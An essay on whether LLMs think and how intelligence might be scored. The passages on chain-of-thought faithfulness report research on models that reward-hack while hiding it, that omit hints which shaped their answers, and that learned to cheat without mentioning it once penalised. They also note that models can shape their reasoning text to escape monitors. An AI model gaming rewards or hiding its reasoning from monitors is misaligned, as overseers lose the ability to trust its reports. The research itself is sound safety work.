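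The linguist Emily Bender makes a more sweeping argument. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), she and Alexander Koller argue that a system trained only on the form of language, such as marks on a page, cannot learn its meaning, which they take to be a relation between the form and something outside language. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place. Its small talk is convincing. But when a bear attacks the islander and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

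Any current chatbot can give sensible advice about a bear and some sticks, so if the story was a forecast of what training on text could achieve, it was wrong. Bender and Koller could still say that the chatbot is only rearranging what people have written about bears, and that the advice has no meaning for it. But then a system can lack meaning and still do everything the octopus supposedly couldn't do. Their argument also applies only to systems trained on form alone. They allowed that a system might learn some meaning if its training connected words to something else, and developers now train models on images and on code that a computer runs and tests. The result of running a program depends on the program, not on what people usually write about programs.

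Bender is right that fluent text can be misleading. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) compare seeing a mind behind fluent text to seeing faces in clouds. They add that LLMs keep up the impression far longer than ELIZA did, but that this may only strengthen the illusion. Still, they don't claim that every psychological description of an LLM is mistaken.

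### Whether prediction explains thinking away

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines "debunking arguments", which use facts about how an LLM works or was trained to undermine the impression that it has a mind. In one kind, critics argue that prediction already explains what the model does, so there is no need to suppose that it thinks. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this works only if the two explanations compete and prediction is the better one.

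The explanations may be compatible, just as Newman's mosaics could be both colored stones and pictures. Anyone who says that an LLM can't have beliefs because it only multiplies matrices needs to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to neurons. "Predicting the next token" describes the model's task without specifying how the model does it. Continuing "2 + 2 =" is a problem in arithmetic, and continuing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a problem in logic. A model might fail to learn logic from such examples, but the task doesn't prevent it from learning.

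Explaining a model's answers as prediction is simpler, but that explanation fits wrong answers as well as right ones. Another explanation for a model's success on a story about a character's false belief is that the model can keep track of what people believe. If so, it should also succeed on quite different stories, and testing it on them could show that this explanation is wrong.

Other debunking arguments try to show that LLMs are not trained in a way that would produce thinking. Bender and three coauthors wrote in 2021 that an LLM's text is not grounded in "any model of the world" or of the reader's state of mind, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a model could learn to represent what people want while learning to predict what they write, especially if developers then train it on people's ratings of its answers.

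Researchers can look inside a network for representations like these. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that activity representing Texas, which the prompt didn't mention, contributed to the answer "Austin". When they replaced it with activity representing California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model was predicting the next token, as the colleague says, but it used an intermediate step to do so. The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

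Grzankowski and colleagues accept that some debunking arguments have force. For example, when a model produces text that reports a feeling, the many human reports of feelings in its training data are a good explanation, and there is no need to suppose that the model feels anything. They defend "modest inflationism", the view that people can say an LLM believes or wants something if those words have an undemanding meaning. A belief might just be an internal state that represents something as true and has the right effects on behavior. They are much more cautious about consciousness.

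They consider the objection that this makes their position trivial, since anyone can make "LLMs have beliefs" true by choosing an undemanding enough meaning for "beliefs". They answer that the undemanding meaning still refers to a real, if leaner, kind of mental state. But much of the colleague's disagreement is about whether such a state counts as mental. He could accept that the network represents Texas and still not call that a belief.

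### Association and inference

The philosophers Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argued in 2024 that LLMs don't think because they aren't rational. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, set out the argument as follows:

1. If LLMs think, they are rational, meaning that most of their inferences are correct.
2. If LLMs think, they are not rational.
3. Therefore, LLMs do not think.

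Stoljar and Zhang argue for the second premise by saying that an LLM's beliefs, if it had any to reason from, would be about words. It might believe that "France" often follows "Paris is in", but this is a poor reason to conclude anything about where Paris is. If an LLM did think, it would constantly make the mistake of drawing conclusions about the world from beliefs about words. Stoljar and Zhang think it is better to say that such a system doesn't think than to say that its thinking is extremely irrational.

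Gottlieb and colleagues reject the first premise. A teacher who finds a bad inference in a student's homework doesn't conclude that the student made no inference. Making a bad inference is a way of thinking, so a system that is irrational in this sense must be thinking.

They doubt that LLMs make inferences at all, but this doesn't rule out thinking, because people also think by association. For instance, the word "unscrupulous" may make someone think of lawyers without her concluding anything about them. Gottlieb and colleagues distinguish association from inference by what can change each. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk will feel sick the next time she smells it, even if she learns that the fish had been poisoned and lutefisk is otherwise harmless. The reaction may fade if she smells lutefisk many times without getting sick (extinction), or change if she comes to connect the smell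 with something pleasant (counterconditioning). By contrast, a person can give up a conclusion as soon as she learns that her reason for it was false.

Gottlieb and colleagues apply this test to the ways people change what an LLM does. If a model has learned to follow "sleep" with "furiously", training it on text where those words rarely occur together will weaken the connection. They classify this as extinction, and training on human ratings as counterconditioning. They exclude changes to settings such as output randomness, which they compare to interfering with a brain through electrodes.

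Gottlieb and colleagues conclude that LLMs, if they think at all, probably think only by association. Conversation is the hardest case for them. If a user writes that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, then asks about 4, a model can answer 9, as if it had worked out the rule. A model can also change its answer when a user gives it a reason to. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that the network's weights, the values that training adjusts, stay the same throughout a conversation. They assume that a model stores any beliefs it has in its weights, so nothing a user types can become one of its beliefs, and therefore can't be its reason for anything.

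That assumption is doubtful. A person with severe amnesia may be unable to store new facts, but she can still draw a conclusion from what someone has just told her. Gottlieb and colleagues count momentary judgments as thoughts, along with lasting beliefs, but they don't adequately explain why a network's temporary activity as it processes a prompt couldn't include such judgments. Extinction also typically takes many repetitions, whereas a single error message changed what the invoice agent did next.

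Whether an LLM agent thinks therefore depends partly on which kind of thinking someone means. If association is enough, an LLM that has any mental representations very probably thinks. Inference is harder to establish. The step from Dallas to Texas to Austin looks like reasoning, but a critic could describe it as two associations in a row. Gottlieb and colleagues assume that thinking doesn't have to be conscious. If it does, these experiments don't settle the question.

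### What the written steps add

An agent's chain of thought seems to offer more direct evidence, since anyone can read it. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed how much writing out the steps could help. They put a few solved examples in the prompt before each question. Google's PaLM model solved 17.9 percent of a set of grade-school math problems when the examples gave only the answers, and 56.9 percent when they also showed the steps.

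Wei and colleagues tested whether the model simply benefited from producing more tokens before it answered. Having it write a row of dots first didn't help much, and neither did having it write the steps after the answer. The steps had to come first, and their content mattered. But they left open whether the network was actually reasoning.

Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains why writing down intermediate results helps a model. A model can do only so many steps in sequence in one pass through its network, a limit researchers call its depth. Writing lets it do more. A network with 100 layers, each using the results of the one before, can do about 100 steps in sequence for each token. If it writes 1,000 tokens before answering, it can do up to about 100,000 steps in sequence, but only by passing results through the written tokens. This gives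 researchers some hope of monitoring how a model solves a long problem.

Developers could change this by giving models more depth. Reports in September 2026 suggested that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", which runs the same layers several times before producing each token. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra and other leading models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's (吕, 2026, *OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应*). If so, Astra still has to write out its work on long problems. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, warned that many more repetitions would make it impossible to monitor a model by reading its chain of thought.

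### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which many readers took as proof that models with a long chain of thought don't really reason. They tested models on four puzzles that they could make gradually harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The others involved crossing a river, swapping checkers and rearranging blocks. A simulator checked every move. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its thinking mode on and off, as well as DeepSeek's R1, which writes a long chain of thought, and V3, which doesn't.

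On the easiest puzzles, the models without a long chain of thought did as well or better. On harder ones the chain of thought helped, but beyond a certain size every model's success rate fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. Their ability also varied between puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could nearly always complete the 31 moves of a five-disk Tower of Hanoi, but it failed at a river crossing that takes only 11.

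Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Claude as a coauthor. He later said he had written it partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes. But he was right that some of the larger river crossings were impossible to solve, and that Apple had counted them as failures anyway. He also reported that models could write a short program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and argued that they had failed at the larger puzzles because they couldn't fit all the moves into their answers. The moves for 15 disks indeed wouldn't fit, since at about ten tokens per move they take more than 300,000 tokens, and the models had about 64,000. But ten disks take only about 10,000 tokens, and the models failed there too.

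Small errors can also add up to a sudden collapse. If a model gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time, its chance of a perfect solution is 0.999 raised to the number of moves. That is 97 percent for five disks, 36 percent for ten and under 2 percent for twelve, even though its accuracy on each move is the same. Accumulated errors can't explain the river crossings, where the models typically went wrong within the first few moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the models had seen few examples of these puzzles in training.

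Grzankowski and colleagues discuss this way of arguing from failures. If a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, she has probably memorized the answers. But a failure can have other causes. Models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry" partly because their input came in tokens rather than letters. People also make predictable mistakes, and no one concludes that they can't reason. For example, many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although it was Noah's ark. Still, a patient child with a pencil can follow the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi, and the models Apple tested couldn't do so reliably.

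Later systems have solved far larger puzzles than the ones those models failed on. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They asked a small model for only one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among several answers, so much of the reliability came from the code around the model. But newer models can also do far more than those Apple tested, as Claude's contribution to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows. Apple's study is good evidence that a long and fluent chain of thought didn't guarantee reliable reasoning in early 2025, but not of a permanent limit.

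### Whether the text shows how the model reached its answer

A chain of thought can contain plausible reasoning that had little influence on the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a set of examples in which the correct answer was always A. The models became more likely to choose A, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

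Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each question with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain option, or an answer left in a file's hidden data. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 percent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

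They also trained a model on tasks where it could get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. The model learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99 percent of the questions, but in most versions of the experiment it mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

Looking inside the network can reveal the same mismatch. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. But when they asked Claude how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. They also asked it for a calculation involving the cosine of a large number and told it that someone had already got 4. Claude wrote out a calculation that led to 4, but they found that it had worked backward from 4 to get an intermediate value.

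None of this shows that the models don't think, because people also give wrong explanations of their own choices. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers favored the pair on the far right by almost four to one. None of them mentioned its position when explaining their choice, and most denied that it could have mattered. The position had influenced them without their knowing it, and something similar may have happened in the models.

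How much the text matters depends on the task. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut the text short or inserted a mistake, then let the model answer. This often changed the answer on some tasks and hardly ever did on others. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that a chain of thought is more revealing when a model can't do the task without it. In their experiments, models had trouble hiding what they were doing when they needed the text to work something out. Most of the hints in Chen's experiment required no written steps, because the model could just copy an answer.

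### When training changes the text

Developers can accidentally make a chain of thought less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning by mistake. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

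This was a small run, and Google didn't use it for any released model. In a similar run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty was probably responsible. In a deliberate experiment in 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had similarly found that a model penalized for writing about its plans to cheat learned to cheat without writing about them.

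Another reason for caution is that a model able to control what it writes in its chain of thought could leave out something a monitor was looking for. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any other current model on a test of this ability.

### What people can infer from the label

When a product displays text labelled "thinking", the model has usually produced extra tokens before answering, which tends to improve its answers to problems with many steps. The text may not be complete, or even be the model's own chain of thought, because some companies show only a summary. Users also can't tell from the label whether the model makes inferences, only associates, or has experiences.

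A plan to cheat in the text is good reason to check the work, but trusting the work because the text mentions no such plan is much riskier. At the start of Google's training run, the model left 11.2 percent of its hacks unmentioned. Assuming it never mentioned a hack it hadn't made, finding no mention would have divided the odds of a hack by about nine at the start of training and by less than three at the end. In Chen's experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet left out the hint 75 percent of the time, so finding no mention of a hint was almost no evidence that it hadn't used one. A manager who wants to know whether an agent cheated would do better to look at its edits and tests.

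To check whether the sentence about London time led the invoice agent to the right line of code, the engineer can delete that sentence and run the model several times from that point. If the model makes the same edit every time, it could have found the bug without writing the sentence, and the explanation she read may be right about the bug but wrong about how the agent found it.

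## Definitions of intelligence turned into scores

Several researchers have tried to settle the argument over "intelligent" by defining the word precisely enough to produce a score. These definitions are explications in Carnap's sense, so nobody can prove them false, but people can check whether they get the clear cases right and whether anyone can calculate the score. People can also compare them with other reasonable definitions, which often rank the same systems differently.

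### Legg and Hutter's formula

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, is the best-known attempt to turn a definition of intelligence into a score. Legg and Hutter started from psychologists' definitions, which included the capacity to profit from experience, the ability to solve new problems and, from Edwin Boring, whatever intelligence tests measure. Most of the definitions describe someone who succeeds in a situation they couldn't fully foresee. Legg and Hutter therefore define intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They leave out reasoning, planning and knowledge because these are ways of achieving goals, and a machine might have other ways.

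In the formal version, the agent and its environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number. Rewards take the place of instructions because many agents, including dogs and cats, can't follow an explanation of what someone wants. The agent's intelligence is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

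- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, with a limit on the total reward each can pay out.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, averaged over any chance events.
- K(μ) is the complexity of μ, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen computer (the reference machine) behave like μ.

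Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains that the weights can't all be equal because there are infinitely many environments. Favoring simple environments also favors agents that try simple explanations first.

The formula gets many clear cases right. A program that presses the same button whatever happens scores poorly, and one that learns from its rewards does better. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI scores highest, though no real computer could run it. On this definition, "intelligent", like "fly", describes a result regardless of what produces it, so a look-up table like Block's would score exactly as high as any agent that behaved the same way.

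However, nobody can calculate the score, because finding K(μ) would require ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can tell which of those programs would run forever. Legg and Joel Veness accept in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that the formula is only a theoretical definition and doesn't suit direct tests of real agents. They estimated the score by generating random programs in a tiny programming language and using each one as an environment.

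Oddly, the formula also gives little weight to some useful work. A company's billing system takes millions of bits to describe, so repairing it would add almost nothing to the invoice agent's score. A defender of the formula could answer that an agent able to repair billing systems would also do well in many simpler environments. That is plausible, but someone would have to test it, since LLM agents sometimes fail at simple things.

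### How one bit can change the winner

Suppose there are only two environments, a lever and a maze. Agent A earns 0.9 with the lever and 0.1 in the maze, and agent B earns 0.6 and 0.9. If the lever has a complexity of 1 bit and the maze 3 bits, their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. A scores 0.9/2 + 0.1/8 = 0.4625, and B scores 0.6/2 + 0.9/8 = 0.4125, so A is more intelligent by this measure.

But complexity depends on the reference machine. On a machine with a built-in command for drawing mazes, describing the maze could take 1 bit and describing the lever 3. The agents would behave as before, but B would now be far ahead.

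| Complexity of lever and maze | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit and 3 bits | 0.4625 | 0.4125 |
| 1 bit and 2 bits | 0.475 | 0.525 |
| 3 bits and 1 bit | 0.1625 | 0.525 |

Shortening the maze's description by one bit is enough to put B ahead. A leads only if the lever is weighted more than about 2.7 times as heavily as the maze.

Mathematicians usually answer worries about the choice of reference machine by pointing out that switching machines changes the complexity of any object by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two machines. This is reassuring when the complexities are huge and the translator is short, but it doesn't help rank two agents when one bit can decide their order, because a translator may easily take hundreds of bits.

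The problem extends beyond the toy case. Hibbard (2014) recounts in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* his proof that for any environment, there is a reference machine that makes every agent's score depend almost entirely on that environment. For example, someone who wanted chess to determine nearly all of the score could choose a machine whose shortest program is a chess opponent. Hibbard mentions Legg and Hutter's suggestion of picking the machine with the fewest internal states, which would at least make it harder to choose a machine to suit a favorite agent.

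*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) defines a wider family of intelligence measures, each of which adds up an agent's results across environments using any non-negative weights. One agent scores at least as high as another on all of these measures only if it does at least as well in every environment. If it does worse in even one, a measure that puts all the weight on that environment will score it lower.

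LLMs and people are very far from meeting that condition. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others, and they argue against placing minds on a single scale of intelligence. Someone has to choose a purpose before the formula can rank a person and an LLM. The ranking need not be arbitrary, because some weights suit a given purpose better than others.

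### Skill or speed of learning

François Chollet, a computer scientist then at Google, thought adding up results was a mistake. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can produce skill at almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so skill alone shows little about the system. He defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. Roughly, a system scores higher if it learns to handle harder new situations with less built-in knowledge and practice.

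By this definition, someone who plays good chess after a hundred games is more intelligent than someone who needed ten thousand to reach the same level. Chen and his coauthors would disagree, since they don't count slow learning against LLMs.

Chollet's full formula relies on the same kind of complexity as Legg and Hutter's, and nobody can calculate it exactly either. He therefore also wrote a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, in which a hidden rule turns one grid into the other. The player must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require little knowledge beyond counting, simple geometry and the idea of an object, and each has its own rule, so memorized answers shouldn't help.

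For years, language models did very badly on ARC-AGI. GPT-4o solved about 5 percent of the first set. Then in December 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3 solved 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent when it used 172 times as much computing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, released a harder set in March 2025. GPT-5 solved about 10 percent of that set in August 2025, and GPT-5.2 solved about 53 percent in December.

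These percentages measure skill at the puzzles. They would measure efficiency only if all test-takers started with roughly the same knowledge and practice, which they don't. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview partly on public ARC puzzles. In 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, built the Tiny Recursive Model, a network about ten thousand times smaller than a large LLM, and trained it on this kind of puzzle. It solved about 40 percent of the first set, while GPT-4.5 solved about 10 percent. Judged by these scores, the tiny network is far more intelligent than GPT-4.5, though it can only solve the kind of puzzle it was trained on.

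In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter distinguish tests of what someone can already do from "dynamic tests", in which the tester gives feedback after each attempt and sees how quickly the person improves. Psychologists seldom use dynamic tests because they take so much of the tester's time, but a computer can do the tester's job. The third version of ARC, released in 2026, is much more like a dynamic test. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to find out by trial and error the rules and how to win.

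Other definitions give learning no weight. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) defines intelligence as the ability to take examples of a concept and produce more, well enough that a chosen set of judges can't tell them from the originals. A system that has memorized its answers and can no longer learn still qualifies. The Turing test is the special case where the concept is human conversation. Ng also accepts a species producing offspring as a valid expression of intelligence. If that includes an oak tree dropping acorns, as it seems to, the definition counts something as intelligent that clearly isn't.

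### Levels and percentages

Legg returned to the subject in *Levels of AGI* (2023), which he wrote with Meredith Ringel Morris and others at Google DeepMind. They rate a system on performance and generality separately. The performance levels above "no AI" are:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the median skilled adult |
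| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Morris and colleagues assign AI systems a level either in one narrow area or across a wide range of tasks. They rate AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow. They placed the ChatGPT of 2023 at the emerging level of general intelligence because it did as well as skilled adults on some tasks but not on most. They list calculator software under "no AI", although it is superhuman at arithmetic.

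Morris and colleagues also exclude physical tasks, which settles the argument about Stephen Hawking's body by stipulation. They do require a system to be able to learn new skills. But they published no test, so there are no official ratings of the models of late 2026, and anyone who wants to rate one must first decide which tasks to include. Suppose a model outperforms 99 percent of skilled adults on six of ten kinds of task and falls below the median on the other four. It would be rated "virtuoso" if "general" means "on most tasks", but only "emerging" if it means "on nearly all".

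*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and many coauthors, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten areas of ability from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence and makes each worth 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent.

| Area | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
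| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and the models of late 2026 would presumably score higher. The scores for each area are more informative than the total. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and zero for storing long-term memories, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model with 90 percent overall and a zero for memory would still have a kind of amnesia. If only knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted, GPT-5 would score 97 percent.

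A single total score makes more sense for people than for models. *Universal Intelligence* describes Charles Spearman's finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which he attributed to a general factor he called *g*. Because of that pattern, a person's overall score helps predict how she will do on a test she hasn't taken. Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten areas from research on people, but a model that scores well in one area may score badly in another. GPT-5, for example, got full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories.

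The zero also raises the old question of what counts as part of the agent. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long prompts and searches of outside files as workarounds that hide what the model lacks. But the harness around the invoice agent can save a note about the time-zone problem and load it next week. For a manager deciding whether to explain the billing system again, the relevant score is that of the model and harness together.

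These measures give conflicting results for real systems as well as imaginary ones. The Tiny Recursive Model beats GPT-4.5 on ARC, but it would score almost zero on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure because it can't read a sentence. Morris and colleagues could simply classify it as narrow. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reports on another new test, in which some newer LLMs did worse than older ones. A few months earlier, an amateur researcher had used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old mathematical problem.

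### What five scientists meant by the word

In September 2026 the science magazine *Undark* asked five scientists whether AI is intelligent. In *А ИИ вообще разумен?*, a summary of the interviews for a Russian news site, Antipov (2026) concludes that the scientists couldn't agree on what counts as intelligence.

Anima Anandkumar, a computer scientist, defined intelligence as the ability to learn from data and adapt to one's surroundings. AI systems do both, so she sees no reason to deny that they are intelligent. Her example was a weather model she helped develop, which calculates forecasts tens of thousands of times faster than traditional methods. Her definition is easy to apply, but it is so broad that a spam filter that learns from email seems to meet it. The weather model would score close to zero under the definition used by Hendrycks and colleagues.

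The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that a model could reliably apply its own advice in an unfamiliar setting. In her example, ChatGPT may correctly tell someone with a broken dishwasher to press the red button to the left of the door, but the machine may have two red buttons. A person looking at it would probably work out which one the instructions meant. Mitchell thinks researchers separate reasoning too readily from acting in the world. She also counts social skill as part of intelligence. Someone who can't repair a car can find a good mechanic, explain the fault and agree on the work, and she thinks AI systems are still well behind people at this.

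The psychologist Alison Gopnik doubted that there is any single ability called intelligence. People use different abilities for different problems, and some interfere with each other. Wanting a particular result quickly, for example, conflicts with exploring something that has no obvious use. A small child may spend hours dropping things and opening boxes just to see what happens. If Gopnik is right, adding up scores is a mistake however they are weighted. Legg and Hutter could answer that their formula credits exploration, but only when it leads to more reward later.

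Emily Bender held to her view that fluent text is no proof of thought, because readers supply the meaning themselves.

Anandkumar and Mitchell might agree about everything the weather model can do and everything a chatbot does when faced with a dishwasher, and still disagree about what "intelligent" means, so their dispute is partly about the word. But Mitchell also made a prediction about the two buttons, which can be tested by connecting an agent to a camera and putting it in front of a dishwasher.

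### Mitchell's advice on experiments

In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, Mitchell argues that researchers lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026), she says that cognitive scientists have a much broader idea of intelligence than "just solving tasks". Her main practical advice is for AI researchers to learn from psychologists who study babies and animals, subjects that can't explain how they got an answer.

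In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions they didn't know the answers to, Hans began to fail, because he had been watching for slight movements that questioners made when he reached the right number. Collecting more correct answers would never have revealed this. Pfungst had to think of another way the horse might be succeeding, then arrange a test in which that way wouldn't work.

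Martha Lewis and Mitchell ran a similar test on language models in 2024. In a typical puzzle, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and the player has to change "i j k l" in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell then showed the player a reordered alphabet and asked the same kind of question. People did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and GPT-4 did noticeably worse, which suggests that the models had relied partly on familiarity with the ordinary alphabet. Much better models have appeared since, but researchers can repeat the test on them.

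Mitchell also advises researchers to study how a system succeeds and fails, not only how often. In 2025 Claas Beger, Mitchell and colleagues asked models to state the rule they had used on simple puzzles in the style of ARC. Some models matched people's accuracy when the puzzles came as text. But more often than people's rules, the models' rules described a surface pattern that happened to give the right grid instead of the idea the puzzle's designer intended. A person and a model with the same score can therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to solve the next puzzle.

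This approach doesn't produce a single number and takes much longer than running a benchmark, but the engineer can use the result. If she renames all the files and functions and the invoice agent still finds the bug, she has better reason to expect it to find bugs in code it has never seen.

### A limit measured in perplexity

Little depended on which score people preferred until November 30, 2026, when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the measure, calling it the "closest approximation of model IQ".

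Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. It is calculated from the loss, the average of −log p that training lowers, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as unsure of the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He says that most techniques in AI only harness an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently compress, an enormous body of data. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, by giving the likeliest tokens the shortest codes.

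Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Perplexity avoids a problem with most benchmarks, which become useless once models get nearly everything right. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes it as a good candidate for one measure of progress.

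Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Pachocki himself notes that a chain of thought doesn't lower a model's perplexity. Loss therefore leaves out much of what turned text predictors into capable agents.

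*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures behind Kaplan's argument, comparing the loss of three OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The last column adds the share of the first set of ARC puzzles that each model solved. The o3 result is for the released version at a medium setting.

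| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capabilities index | ARC puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | about 5% |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 | about 10% |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 | about 53% |

GPT-4.5 is the most intelligent of the three by loss, but o3 is well ahead on both other measures. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's lead over GPT-4o on the other measures to reinforcement learning. A loss limit set between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3. Neither ranking is simply wrong. Benchmarks tend to favor math, science and code, which reinforcement learning improves most. But a limit meant to prevent danger has to track what models can do, and loss did not do that for these models.

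Kaplan also argues that a limit on loss would be easy to game. A company could stay within it by training a smaller model on text and then using far more reinforcement learning, which may be harder to do safely. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so nobody can directly compare OpenAI's 0.76 with a figure from Anthropic.

Perplexity has another weakness as a measure of how far AI exceeds people. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had people play a next-token guessing game and found that the players did worse than even fairly small language models. By this measure, AI was already superhuman when it couldn't reliably fix a bug. A company can use perplexity to compare a new model with its last one, but needs other tests to compare either with a person.

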